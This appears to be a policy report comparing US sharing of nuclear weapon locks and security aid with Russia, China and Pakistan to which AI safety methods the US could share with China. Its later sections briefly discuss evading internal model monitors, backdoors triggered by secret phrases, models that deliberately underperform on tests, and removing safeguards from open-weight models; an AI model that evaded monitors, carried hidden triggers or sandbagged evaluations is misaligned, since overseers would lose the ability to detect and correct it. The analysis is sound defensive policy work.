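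Some experts wanted a much larger program. Finlay and Rojansky argued in late 2009 for one modeled on Nunn-Lugar, with joint scientific research and a clear assurance that it was not a first step toward disarming Pakistan. They warned Congress against making aid depend on American access to A.Q. Khan, because similar conditions had annoyed Russia and achieved little. But Pakistan, which was building up its arsenal and thought the United States might try to seize it, was in a different position from Russia in the 1990s, which needed money badly and no longer expected an American attack. Joshi and Kassenova proposed bringing in China as a partner that Pakistanis would find easier to trust, though they knew of no Chinese work with Pakistan on nuclear security.

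It is unclear whether the American program continued after 2007. That year, officials reportedly discussed a second phase with more equipment and safety devices, but some observers believed the program had ended. American and Pakistani officials reportedly met again in May 2009 to discuss shipping highly enriched uranium out of Pakistan and destroying dangerous radioactive material, but Pakistan denied any talks took place. By 2016 Pakistan had a Centre of Excellence that taught physical protection, accounting and personnel reliability, much the same subjects as the American courses.

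Little is publicly known about American help to Pakistan in 2025 and 2026, but such help has become politically harder to give in one respect. In December 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on the state agency that develops Pakistan's ballistic missiles, and a White House official warned that Pakistan might eventually be able to strike American territory. An administration that believes this would find it awkward to give Pakistan a device that makes its warheads more dependable.

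The danger that first worried Washington remains. SIPRI estimated Pakistan's arsenal at about 170 warheads in early 2025, compared with 110 to 130 in the Congressional Research Service's report nine years earlier. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. India's targets included the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which looks after the warheads. An attack so close to the headquarters gives Pakistani commanders a reason to move the warheads sooner in the next crisis, when they will have to rely on whatever locks their own engineers have built.

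## What decided whether technology was shared

In 1963 Americans explained nuclear weapon locks to their main enemy, the Soviet Union. Four decades later Washington refused to supply locks to Pakistan, its partner in the war in Afghanistan. So friendship alone did not decide what the United States shared. The table compares the cases and lists China and Pakistan twice, because each received basic help but not locks.

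| Case | What one side sought or offered | Complexity | Earlier contact between engineers | Political climate | Legal status | What the US shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Idea of a coded lock | Basic | None between weapons laboratories | Main enemy; Cuban crisis | Unclassified, no agreement needed | The idea |
| France, 1970s | Help with missiles and safety, then advice on warheads | Mostly complex | Grew during the program | Ally outside NATO's command | Weapons data off limits; advice on the trigger doubtful | Safety principles, missile help, probably warhead advice |
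| Russia, 1993–2007 | Monitoring of stored warheads | Complex, but outside the weapon | Close, from 1988 | Friendly, later cooler | Unclassified work under an agreement | Joint work on a Russian system |
| China, about 1982 | Locks | Complex | Visits since 1978 | Shared opposition to Moscow | Details of locks classified | Nothing |
| China, 1994–98 | Guarding and accounting; interest in weapons safety | Basic; complex | Sixteen years of visits, few joint projects | Engagement, with fear of spying | Unclassified work allowed | Guarding and accounting only |
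| Pakistan, 2001–07 | Fences, sensors, training | Basic | Little | Wartime partner, deep distrust | Treaty unclear | Almost $100 million of help |
| Pakistan, 2001–07 | Locks | Complex | Little | The same | Treaty objection; details classified | Nothing |

### Ding's explanation

Most earlier scholars had asked whether a government wanted to help a rival. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also asks whether the government's engineers were able to help.

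Ding argues that sharing a complex safety measure takes more trust than sharing a simple one. An engineer can quickly explain a fence or an early coded switch, and the recipient's own people can do the rest. A complex measure requires tacit knowledge, so specialists from both countries have to work on it together. It also lies close to military secrets, so they must keep judging how much they may say, and each must trust that the other is not trying to learn more than that. He thinks this trust comes from repeated contact over technical problems. Without that contact, engineers cannot pass on a complex measure even if the leaders of both countries want them to.

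Ding used archives and 20 interviews to test the argument on four cases in which the United States considered helping a rival. The cases fit into a two-by-two table.

| | Little technical contact | Close technical contact |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic measure** | Shared: Soviet Union | Sharing expected, no case |
| **Complex measure** | Not shared: China, Pakistan | Shared: Russia |

The table allows two comparisons. American engineers had little contact with their counterparts in the Soviet Union, China or Pakistan, and the United States shared the safety measure only with the Soviet Union, the one case where it was basic. The measure was complex in Russia, China and Pakistan, and the United States helped only Russia, the one country whose engineers had close contact with Americans. Ding's argument can also explain why the same administration gave Pakistan fences but not locks, a difference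 that is hard to attribute to how much Washington liked Pakistan.

France was an ally, but its history also fits the theory. Cooperation began with missiles and safety, and advice on warheads probably came after several years of meetings. This is weak support, since an ally would probably get more help under almost any theory.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the weapon locks, which is that past contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The Soviet case is a poor example because the idea of a lock reached Moscow before the weapons engineers had met, and the Russian monitoring project is a much better one.

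### What the helper wants

The main alternative explanations start with Washington's motives. In 1993, Steven Miller weighed the safety benefits of assisting new nuclear states against the damage to nonproliferation. Peter Feaver added the concern that safer weapons encourage states to keep them at higher readiness. On this view, Washington shares technology when the gain in safety outweighs these risks.

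Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, turned the choice into a set of formal models. They start from a dilemma. Denying materials to would-be nuclear states makes it more likely that those which go ahead anyway will build unsafe arsenals. The United States can then keep up the pressure, attack, or give up on nonproliferation in that case and help make the weapons safer. The best choice depends on three factors:

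- American preferences. A "purist" government puts stopping proliferation first, while a "pragmatist" gives more weight to living safely with a new nuclear state.
- The type of state, meaning its size, its friendliness to the United States and its willingness to take risks.
- How far the state has got. It may not have a weapon yet, may have one but not have deployed it, may be deploying, or may have finished.

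The model for a small enemy such as North Korea is a signaling game, in which each government tries to influence what the other believes about it. North Korea does best if no type of US government attacks, and the United States does best if no type of North Korean government deploys.

A simple example, with numbers that are not Feaver and Niou's, shows why an offer of help could matter in such a game. Suppose that deploying weapons is worth 1 to North Korea if nobody attacks and −9 if somebody does. If it thinks the chance of an attack is *q*, deployment is worth (1 − *q*) − 9*q*, or 1 − 10*q*, on average, so it will deploy only if *q* is below one in ten. An American offer to make the weapons safer would be a sign that Washington did not plan to attack them, and could push *q* below one in ten. Even a pragmatist government might therefore hide its willingness to help until the weapons were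 deployed.

Four American officers at Harvard were less worried about encouraging proliferation. Their paper, *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), argued that a state commits enormous resources to a bomb long before anyone offers to make it safer, so the offer will hardly affect the decision to build one. This is persuasive about building weapons but less so about deploying them, which a government decides on later and can still reconsider.

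Motives explain some cases well. When Washington considered locks for Pakistan, the country kept its nuclear weapons in pieces, so a lock might have tempted its generals to deploy them. Motives do less to explain why American officials turned China down in about 1982. China had been a nuclear power for eighteen years, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized it as one, and it opposed the Soviet Union. Helping it would have done little harm to nonproliferation.

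Concern about readiness could also explain the pattern Ding found. Scott Sagan's chapter *More Will Be Worse* favors sharing technology that "only improves weapons safety and security" without making forces readier for use. A fence around a depot meets this standard, but a lock on a weapon may not. Sagan's rule and Ding's theory therefore both imply that the United States would share fences with Pakistan but not locks.

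Ding and Sagan differ on measures that are simple but could raise readiness, such as the early coded lock. Ding would expect the United States to share such a measure, but under Sagan's rule it should not. The Kennedy administration shared the idea of the lock even though some officials objected that it could raise Soviet readiness. That favors Ding, but it is only one decision, and the administration may simply have worried more about a rogue Soviet officer than about Soviet readiness.

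### What the recipient wants

A state's command system could also determine whether technology was shared, because it affects whether the state wants locks. Feaver (1992), in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, found little reliable data on new nuclear states, so he worked out from general principles what would shape their systems. Scholars often call a system *assertive* if leaders keep tight control over the ability to fire, which should make them want locks. They call it *delegative* if officers further down can fire on their own, and a government with this kind of system may not want locks.

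This can help explain which countries ask for locks on their nuclear weapons, but not which countries receive them, since China asked and got none. Pakistan refused American locks but says it built its own, so it seems to have objected to the supplier.

The categories are also crude. Vipin Narang, who used them in a book, later wrote of his "long-standing uneasiness" with them in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). Pakistan, for example, looks assertive while its weapons are in pieces, but in a crisis it might have to assemble them and send them toward the front, where local officers would have more control. A leader who wants tight control also does not necessarily need a modern American lock. In his paper for the Nautilus Institute, Narang points out that regional powers can choose from many simpler controls, including rules that require several people to act together.

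### Law and domestic politics

The basic aid is Ding's best evidence against explanations based on law or domestic politics. China and Pakistan received sensors and training under the same laws that impeded the sharing of locks. If those laws or the critics in Congress had ruled out all help to a rival's nuclear program, neither country would have received anything.

But law and politics restrict some kinds of help more than others. Sharing how a modern warhead lock works would reveal classified weapons data, while supplying a fence would not. A president can tell Congress that a fence keeps plutonium away from terrorists, but would find it much harder to defend sending American engineers to work on Chinese warheads. Legal and political limits would therefore allow the US to share basic measures but not devices inside the weapon, which is the pattern Ding attributes to a lack of contact.

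It is unclear whether the aid to Pakistan could have withstood public opposition, because the program was secret for most of its existence. The exchanges with China are better evidence of whether such aid can, because they took place openly.

The legal explanation fits the rivals' cases well. There is no public evidence that the United States ever gave a rival classified details of a device inside a weapon. Russia received the most assistance, but the monitoring system was attached to the container and the joint work was unclassified. Russia is therefore no exception if the limit depended on whether a measure was inside the weapon rather than on how complex it was.

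But the law does not explain why Russia got more than China. It would have been just as legal for American engineers to work on an unclassified monitoring system in Sichuan as in Moscow. Congress can also change the law, as it did in 1994.

Frketic and colleagues thought planners could work with legal limits. They suggested checking each proposal's intent, consequences and the precedent it would set. If the proposed help did not defeat the purpose of a law, officials could design it to comply or ask Congress to amend the law. The officers concluded that the main objections to assistance had all been "overcome in the past".

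That conclusion depends on which cases they studied. Their historical chapter covers Britain, the Soviet Union, France, Israel and Pakistan, but not China, whose request for locks had failed. Anyone who studies mainly cases where Washington helped will naturally find that the obstacles can be overcome.

The officers were more cautious about domestic politics. They said any proposal needs domestic support. Nunn-Lugar had it because its backers presented the program to Congress as a way to dismantle an enemy's weapons, but the officers expected a program that made another country's arsenal safer to have more trouble getting money. They also warned that help for Pakistan would affect American relations with India, and that Japan and South Korea might see help for North Korea as hostile. A lock inside a warhead would probably provoke stronger foreign reactions than a fence, so these reactions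 are another possible cause of Ding's pattern.

### Whether politics decided who had contact

The long history of contact between American and Chinese scientists is the hardest evidence for Ding to explain. His table lists China as having little technical contact, but Hecker describes a relationship older than the one with Russian scientists. By the late 1980s, scientists from several Chinese institutions were working at the Los Alamos accelerator. John Browne, who led the laboratory's physics division, visited several Chinese weapons sites in 1985. Zheng Shaotang, from the Beijing institute that does the theoretical work for China's warheads, visited Los Alamos in 1984 and again in 1988, the year of the first joint tests with the Soviets.

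Through these contacts, a senior official in the Reagan administration knew Chinese weapons scientists personally. Jay Keyworth took over the China connection at Los Alamos when Harold Agnew left, and in 1980 Yang Fujia introduced him to people in the Chinese weapons program. The next year Keyworth became President Reagan's science adviser. He held that post when Agnew brought back the request for locks, probably in 1982, but no public record shows whether anyone consulted him about it.

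In 1994, American agencies narrowed the new laboratory program. Members of the Los Alamos team had warned Hecker that government agencies would control it so closely that it would look nothing like the program with Russia. Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, supported both programs, so he did not cause the difference. On Hecker's account, politics weakened the contact, so the weak contact was not an independent reason the two countries did not share more.

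Ding could fairly reply that an old relationship is not necessarily a close one. The Chinese weapons scientists mostly came in groups of five or six, heard lectures and went home. The Americans and Soviets who measured each other's explosions in 1988 had to do a difficult job together. Such work teaches people much more than a visit does about what the other side will and will not discuss.

Yet politics also came first in Russia, because a summit meeting set up the 1988 tests. In both countries, governments decided whether the engineers could work together. Ding may still be right that the work then made it possible to share things the governments could not have shared before. If engineers need years of joint work before they can pass on a complex measure, a government has to let them start long before it knows which measure it will want to share. But if contact is merely a sign that two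 governments get along, more workshops will not change much.

Russia in the 1990s was also unusual because it had recently collapsed, needed money and feared warhead theft. Hecker adds that the Americans and Russians worked as peers, while the Chinese would have had more to learn. Each of these conditions distinguishes Russia from China and Pakistan as well as close contact does. Ding's cases include only one rival that received a complex measure, so comparing outcomes cannot show which condition mattered.

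Interviews and archives can help show how people reached their decisions. But engineers who cooperated for years are likely to remember trust as decisive, as most of the Americans and Russians Hecker interviewed did. An official who rejected a proposal after reading one memo may not remember it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Ding claims that without contact, engineers cannot share a complex measure even when both governments want them to. The most convincing evidence for this would be a transfer that both governments approved but that failed because the engineers did not trust each other. No such case is known. The United States refused to share the locks with China and Pakistan, so engineers never attempted those transfers.

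Records of those refusals would help test Ding's argument. The Department of Energy may have papers on the Chinese request, and the Bush White House debated the Pakistani one. If officials refused on legal grounds before considering anything else, contact between engineers made no difference at that stage. If they were willing to share until the laboratories told them that nobody could safely explain a lock to people they barely knew, that would strongly support Ding.

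A complex measure outside the weapon would also be a good test, because it would raise fewer legal and political objections. In 1998 Sandia and the Chinese weapons academy were planning one, a system to track shipments of nuclear material remotely, but the exchanges ended before it could serve as a test. Ding's argument would have been supported if both governments had approved the system and the engineers had then been unable to agree on what to tell each other, and weakened if they had succeeded quickly after a few workshops.

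Russia's dealings with China, which began in 1992, can help test whether close technical contact leads nuclear powers to share safety technology, since American law played no part in them. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might have helped China with locks. If it did, the two countries shared what the United States withheld, although two years would have been a short time to build trust. Contact is not enough to bring about such sharing if Russia never helped China in almost thirty years.

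Ding argues only that sharing complex safety technology requires trust between engineers, not that trust is enough. The end of the American program with Russia shows that engineers who trust each other cannot keep a program going when their governments lose interest. Refuting Ding would take an example of a complex safety measure that was successfully shared between engineers who had hardly met.

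### Contact also spreads secrets

The contact that Ding considers necessary is also a good way to learn the other side's secrets. A complex measure requires habits and judgment that a visitor picks up over several months, and a security officer can't censor those the way he can cross out a number in a document before it leaves the laboratory. For example, an engineer who has learned how Americans decide whether a safety switch is reliable has also learned something about how they assess warheads.

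Such knowledge is the "how" that Hecker believes China wanted most. He writes that information about a particular weapon "has a short half-life", while knowing how to run a good laboratory could last forever. The Chinese weapons academy also learned from its Russian partners. After seeing skilled people leave the Russian laboratories or turn to civilian products to keep getting paid, it concluded that a closed nuclear city needs steady money, prestige and a supply of young recruits. No censor would have thought to classify that lesson, though it helps a country maintain a weapons program.

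The helper also gains information, which may be one of its reasons for helping. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* presents a formal model of technical aid to states that are considering nuclear weapons. In the model, aid helps such a state get a bomb sooner, but it also gives the donor a signal of how capable the state's scientists are. This helps the donor decide what else to offer, and the donor will sometimes give up bargaining power to learn it. Safety help can reveal just as much, as Americans found when French designers described their problems. A recipient that understands this will say less. *More Will Be Worse* mentions the fear of exposing organizational weaknesses as well as vulnerable weapons, and a general may be less willing to admit that he distrusts his own officers than that a fence is old.

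This makes the American restrictions on China easier to defend than Hecker allows. Officials who feared spying had a reason to restrict contact, because the contact that would have made weapons safety possible was also the most dangerous kind. But the restrictions also kept Americans from learning much of what they could have about Chinese weapons and their safety.

### Methods that eased distrust

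The specialists who worked with Russia reduced the risk of exposing secrets by using empty containers and an imitation depot, and Stanford's workshops with Chinese analysts used imaginary targets. Such substitutes protect secrets well, but exercises at an invented site cannot show whether the guards at a real one are effective.

A recipient that fears a hidden transmitter or kill switch can build the equipment itself, as Russia did with its warhead monitors, but only if it has capable engineers. Negative guidance can help them if they are willing to describe the device and they believe the answers. The helper also loses most of its ability to check the result, and has to take the recipient's word that the device works and has been installed.

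Reciprocity helps ease the suspicion that one side is only collecting information. Sandia and its Moscow partner tested each other's monitoring systems, so both had something to gain and to lose. Such an exchange is harder when one country is far ahead. It also fails if a government will not reciprocate, as when the US government refused Chinese weapons scientists' request to see the Nevada test site.

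Written limits, like those in the 1994 agreement with Russia, reassure the officials who must approve the work. The limits in that agreement also kept engineers away from the locks and safety switches inside the weapon, and they lasted only as long as both governments accepted them.

Universities and private groups can keep people in touch when official programs stop. After 1999, scientists from the Chinese weapons academy kept meeting American academics and members of the US National Academies. The Stanford workshops that Hecker and Brandt describe grew out of these long relationships, and both sides deliberately included younger specialists. The unofficial nuclear security dialogue that NTI helps run has met several times since 2018. These meetings are easier to arrange because participants cannot commit a government or hand over a device. For the same reason, the younger specialists get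 to know their counterparts but do not build anything with them, and building things together was the kind of contact that mattered most in Russia.

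## Which AI safety methods could be shared with a rival

In 2020 Jason Matheny suggested looking for a "permissive action link for AI", a safety method that the United States would want its rivals to have too. He ran CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up. CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020) notes that he discussed export controls and AI safety on a podcast that August. The commission's 2021 final report included a version of the idea of a permissive action link for AI.

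### A lock for autonomous weapons

The commission was writing about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* urges the government to "double down" on features that keep unauthorized people from using or reprogramming such weapons. In the full chapter, NSCAI adds that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China. An endnote cites the Soviet case as a precedent but dates it to the 1970s, about a decade too late. In the same note, NSCAI doubts that AI has an equivalent of the permissive action link, which would have to make unauthorized or accidental escalation less likely without greatly improving the weapon's military performance.

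Part of the equivalent for drones would be easy to make. A manufacturer can design a drone to start only after its operator enters a code, and can encrypt the software so that a thief cannot run a copy without the key. An American could explain both ideas without describing any particular drone.

But a code only prevents unauthorized use, and an AI system can also do the wrong thing when an authorized person is using it. In the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding gave the example of a military drone that enters contested waters by accident or because someone has hacked it. A code might stop the hacker, but it would not prevent the accident, because the authorized operator would already have entered the code. Preventing the accident takes better training and testing of the software, which would also make the drone a better weapon.

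### What each method discloses

In AI, "safety" usually covers misuse, accidents and systems that escape their developers' control. Methods for addressing these dangers differ widely, and the nuclear cases suggest sorting them by what the helper must reveal to share them.

| What the helper reveals | AI examples | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A general idea or rule | A form for reporting incidents; a rule that only people may order a nuclear strike | The coded lock, as Americans described it to the Soviets |
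| A technique that both sides can try on a public model | Software for running tests; a way to check whether a monitor works | Sensors on an empty container |
| Knowledge of how to do harm | The tasks in a cyberattack test | Advice on the French trigger |
| Details of a company's own models or defenses | A monitor that reads a model's internal signals | A late lock inside a warhead |

The first two rows resemble basic measures, and the last two resemble complex ones. Many methods have parts in several rows, so a government may be able to share one part and withhold the rest.

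*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists four risks of working with a rival: the research may make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage.

### An incident-reporting format

An incident report describes a case where an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A shared format would define an incident, set how serious it must be to warrant a report, and list what the report must contain, such as the type of system, the harm and what stopped it.

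A recipient would learn almost nothing about American models from a blank form for reporting AI incidents, and could hardly misuse it. The closest nuclear case is the glossary of nuclear material accounting terms that American and Chinese scientists wrote in the 1990s. An AI form would also need agreed terms, because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. A Chinese reader might take an "AI *anquan* incident" to mean a chatbot's dangerous medical advice or a theft of data. Americans could also learn from Chinese experience. RAND pointed out in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting.

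Completed reports are more sensitive. If a report includes a prompt that bypassed a model's safeguards, any reader can use it until the company fixes the problem. A collection of reports also shows where a company's defenses are weak. Pakistan refused to give the United States detailed reports on its nuclear sites for much the same reason.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which information is in scope, restricting who can see the sensitive parts, and putting speed ahead of completeness. That advice suits rivals well. A government could send a rival a short warning that criminals are using AI to attack a certain kind of hospital software, and explain how to block them, without naming the model or revealing the prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries,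 lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its priorities.

The format is of little use unless it is filled in honestly. Bucknall and colleagues say existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and they think data on non-public incidents may be crucial. But governments have a reason to withhold that data, because one that reports its companies' failures looks careless compared with one that reports nothing.

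### A test of cyberattack ability

To find out whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, testers put it on an isolated network with some tools and a target, such as a server with a known flaw. A program checks whether the model broke in, for instance by looking for a file that only an intruder could have read. The testers repeat this with many targets, and the success rate helps the developer decide what safeguards the model needs before release. These tests have become more important because new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

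A recipient of the whole test would learn methods of attack from the tasks, and perhaps which American systems the testers worry about. It would also learn *elicitation*, the instructions and tools that bring out a model's best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Some developers then built the instruction into their products.

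Automatic scoring makes the test even easier to misuse. A developer can have a model attempt each task repeatedly, adjusting the model each time to favor whatever worked. With 100 tasks and 1,000 attempts at each, the developer gets 100,000 graded hacking attempts without paying an expert to grade them. This training also means that a high score no longer shows how the model would do against an unfamiliar target.

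The closest nuclear parallel to a cyber test is the high-speed computers that Washington refused to sell to Russia, which could have used them to maintain old warheads or design new ones. But the United States could share the software that runs a cyber test and withhold the tasks. Britain's AI Safety Institute built one such program, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation built another, Moonshot. Several countries' institutes have used both in a trial. Chinese testers could write their own tasks, much as Russian engineers built their own warhead monitors.

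Negative guidance could also work for AI safety tests. A Chinese team might describe its test, and an American might warn that the test would miss a model that recognizes it and deliberately does badly. The warning would improve the test without revealing how to attack a network.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two governments exchange testing protocols and ways of reducing a few specific risks, including cyberattacks. The exchange would not give China access to the leading American models. One analyst called such access "politically radioactive". In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. Sharing the model would have given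 a rival the ability to find such vulnerabilities, whereas a testing protocol mainly helps a rival measure the models it already has.

### A monitor built into a company's models

A company may want a monitor that alerts it when its model helps a hacker or tries to get around its instructions. Some monitors check only the model's input and output text. Others check the internal numbers the model computes while producing an answer. To build the second type, engineers run the model on many harmless and harmful requests, record these numbers, and train a small program to tell the two groups apart. They then choose how sensitive the monitor should be.

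An internal monitor fits only one model. To explain it fully, the company would have to reveal how the model is built, which examples the engineers used and how often the monitor fails. A rival could use this information to copy parts of the model or to evade the monitor. Even if the monitor catches 99 out of 100 kinds of attack, it doesn't protect against someone who knows which kind it misses. The rival could also train a similar monitor to identify users who criticize its government.

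A monitor that reads an AI model's internal states would be hard to share with a rival, because explaining it could reveal part of how the model works. Later permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, had the same problem, since an engineer could not explain one without revealing part of the warhead. A monitor that reads only text would be easier to share, like the Russian system on the outside of warhead containers, though the monitor's error rates would still be sensitive.

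The two sides could more safely work together on ways to test monitors. They could take a public model, hide known attacks among ordinary requests, and count the missed attacks and false alarms. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in evaluating monitoring systems together than in evaluating the models themselves. Each company could keep its own results secret, as the American and Russian laboratories did with their performance data. But a monitor that works on a public model may fail on a stronger secret one, and neither side would tell the other about the failure.

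### Safety methods that also improve AI

In the RAND commentary, Karson Elmgren argues that many safety methods would also help China build more capable AI. One is training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that get higher ratings. This can teach a model to refuse to help a poisoner, but it can also make the model a better product or teach it Communist Party ideology. Tests of dangerous abilities can help developers train those abilities. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers internally, may one day provide evidence that a system is safe to use. In a few cases it has also inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

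Elmgren adds the seatbelt argument that if Chinese AI became more controllable, China's armed forces might use it in more places while it was still unreliable. Elmgren therefore considers non-technical subjects safer to share, such as incident reporting, risk management rules and how to run a government safety institute. Elmgren admits that some of these could also encourage riskier use.

This differs seriously from the nuclear cases, because a lock did not make a bomb more powerful. It also affects which methods need a government's help to spread. Companies have a commercial reason to copy anything that improves their models, but much less reason to adopt a method that only reduces danger, such as filtering information about weapons out of the training data. Filtering is also one of the safer methods to share, provided that the helper explains how to build a filter but withholds the list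 of what the filter removes, which would be a guide to dangerous material.

Elmgren's argument is weaker for published methods. Anyone can read how training from human feedback works, so an American who refuses to discuss the basics with a Chinese engineer protects nothing. The details that companies keep secret, such as which data work best, are a better reason for caution.

A common reply is that Chinese researchers will soon discover most of the same things. Elmgren sees some truth in this but answers that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if progress at the leading companies speeds up. The lead is already short. Almost all of China's models are open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts *open-weight models* 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, depending on the ability. Anyone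 can download an open-weight model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training.

Suppose Chinese engineers would find a method on their own in three months. If the United States shared it now, it would lose at most three months of advantage, but Chinese AI would also become safer at most three months sooner. If the reply is right, then, both the harm and the benefit of sharing are smaller. It is a good argument for sharing when the method adds little capability and the danger is urgent, as with a fix for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting.

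Another reply is that contact now makes cooperation possible later. Ding told Wang that both countries should build channels between scientists now, in case very powerful AI creates an opening for cooperation. Elmgren agrees that some engagement now may be important, but thinks it can be limited to meetings and governance topics. Such meetings may not build enough trust. The unofficial nuclear talks with China corrected misunderstandings but led to no joint steps, while trust with Russia grew out of shared technical work. Joint tests on a public model would be a reasonable compromise, because engineers would work on a real problem and neither side would have to reveal its best models.

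### Research that might suit rivals

Bucknall and colleagues apply their four risks to four areas of research. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on shared infrastructure or evaluations. A shared computing center for safety research, for example, could also be used to train dangerous models. They assess only the risks and leave the benefits for later work, so a low-risk area is not necessarily a useful one.

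Protocols are written rules and best practices, and they mostly record what both sides already know. Even so, governments sometimes use international standards to favor their own companies.

Verification means checking a claim, for example that a company trained a certain model on certain data. The checker does not have to learn anything else about the model. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly observation planes over each other's territory, similarly limited what observers could learn. Observers could use only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the observed country could supply the plane.

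Verification may be harder than this assessment suggests. An inspector who counts chips in a data center may also see how its owners guard it, and a device that records what a chip does may require detailed knowledge of the chip. NSCAI thought states were unlikely to let foreign inspectors read their weapons' code, and suggested that the weapons could instead keep records of their operation for inspectors to authenticate and spot-check. American and Russian laboratories spent years working on methods to confirm that warheads had been dismantled, but neither government has used those methods. Scientists may be able to develop a method together long before their governments allow its use.

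*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centers are and how capable their internal systems have become. This would prepare for verification and help each government judge how close the other is to catastrophically dangerous AI. But it goes much further than exchanging safety methods. In 1994, the American and Russian presidents agreed to exchange similar information about their warheads, but the exchange never happened.

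*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. It calls research on managing AI's risks "often an area of mutual interest", at least where the research doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. That exception covers much of the bottom row of the table, including the internal monitor.

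The most promising subject on its list is probably the safety of open-weight models. Users can remove such a model's safeguards by retraining it, so researchers are looking for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that retraining does not easily restore it. American and Chinese scientists could work on this with models that are already public, and both countries would gain if the models were less useful to terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander also favor joint work on the security of open models. They warn Washington not to use it to discourage China from releasing them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to make its companies less competitive.

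### Hidden functions in foreign software

Pakistan feared that an American lock might contain a kill switch. American and Chinese companies would have a similar reason to distrust each other's monitors, which could contain a *backdoor*, a hidden function that the maker can trigger. For example, a monitor might ignore any message that includes a secret phrase.

With ordinary software, sharing the source code partly reduces the risk of a hidden backdoor. The recipient can read the code and build the program from it, so nobody can substitute a different version. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification tools in the open and offering large rewards to people who find flaws. But a clever backdoor can look like an accidental bug, and large programs contain many bugs.

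Inspection helps much less if the software is an AI model. An engineer can look at all its billions of weights and still not know which phrase would change its behavior. Testing is also unlikely to find the phrase, because there are about 95 million billion strings of twelve letters (26¹²), and trying them all at a million per second would take about 3,000 years.

*AI Integrity* (2026) describes a way to check whether someone has tampered with a model. A computer calculates a short fingerprint from the model's weights and compares it with the signed fingerprint of the authorized version. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check can reveal changes made after the maker signed the model, but not a backdoor the maker put in before signing.

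It would be better for the recipient to build its own version, as Russia chose to do with its warhead monitors. Chinese companies have the engineers to train a monitor from a written description. They would have to be careful with any training examples the Americans supplied, since these could introduce a backdoor too. The Americans would not know whether the finished monitor worked or whether anyone had switched it on.

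Verification takes more than separate versions, because both governments have to believe the same result. A partner could plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Each side could build its own tool and let the other test it, as Sandia and its Moscow partner did with their monitoring systems. But even a long test of an AI model might miss a hidden trigger.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

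A thief who copies an AI model's weights can make as many further copies as he likes, unlike one who steals a bomb. The owner cannot recover every copy or be sure that any safeguards remain, so a lock can protect a model only until someone obtains an unlocked copy. Easy copying also makes some help simpler. The Soviets had to build their own locks from a general idea, but an American engineer could send working safety software to Beijing in seconds. The recipient might still need advice on how to adapt the software and judge its results.

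Much of the knowledge is also public. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. Weapons scientists never had such open contact with their rivals. American law has no general category like Restricted Data for AI research, although the government can restrict particular products. In June 2026 it used export controls to limit foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

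The small gap between the two countries' AI models also changes the bargain. In the 1990s, China lagged far behind the United States in nuclear security and could offer little in return for help. In AI, it has experience and skilled researchers to offer, which makes a fair exchange easier. But a country that is only a few months ahead may guard its lead more closely than one that is decades ahead. The gap may also be larger than public models suggest, because companies do not release everything they build.

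Finally, private companies hold most of the knowledge that a government might want to share. The American weapons laboratories worked for the Department of Energy, which could approve a project with Russia and pay for it. The engineers who know how a leading AI model's monitor works work for a company that keeps such details from its American competitors, let alone Chinese ones. *AI Security Priorities* recommends keeping cooperation on safety separate from commercial coordination, but a monitor can be both a safety measure and a trade secret. The two governments could agree to exchange a method that the companies then refuse to hand over.

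## US-China talks on AI safety, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024. By early December 2026 the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. There is no public evidence that either has given the other a method for making AI safer.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

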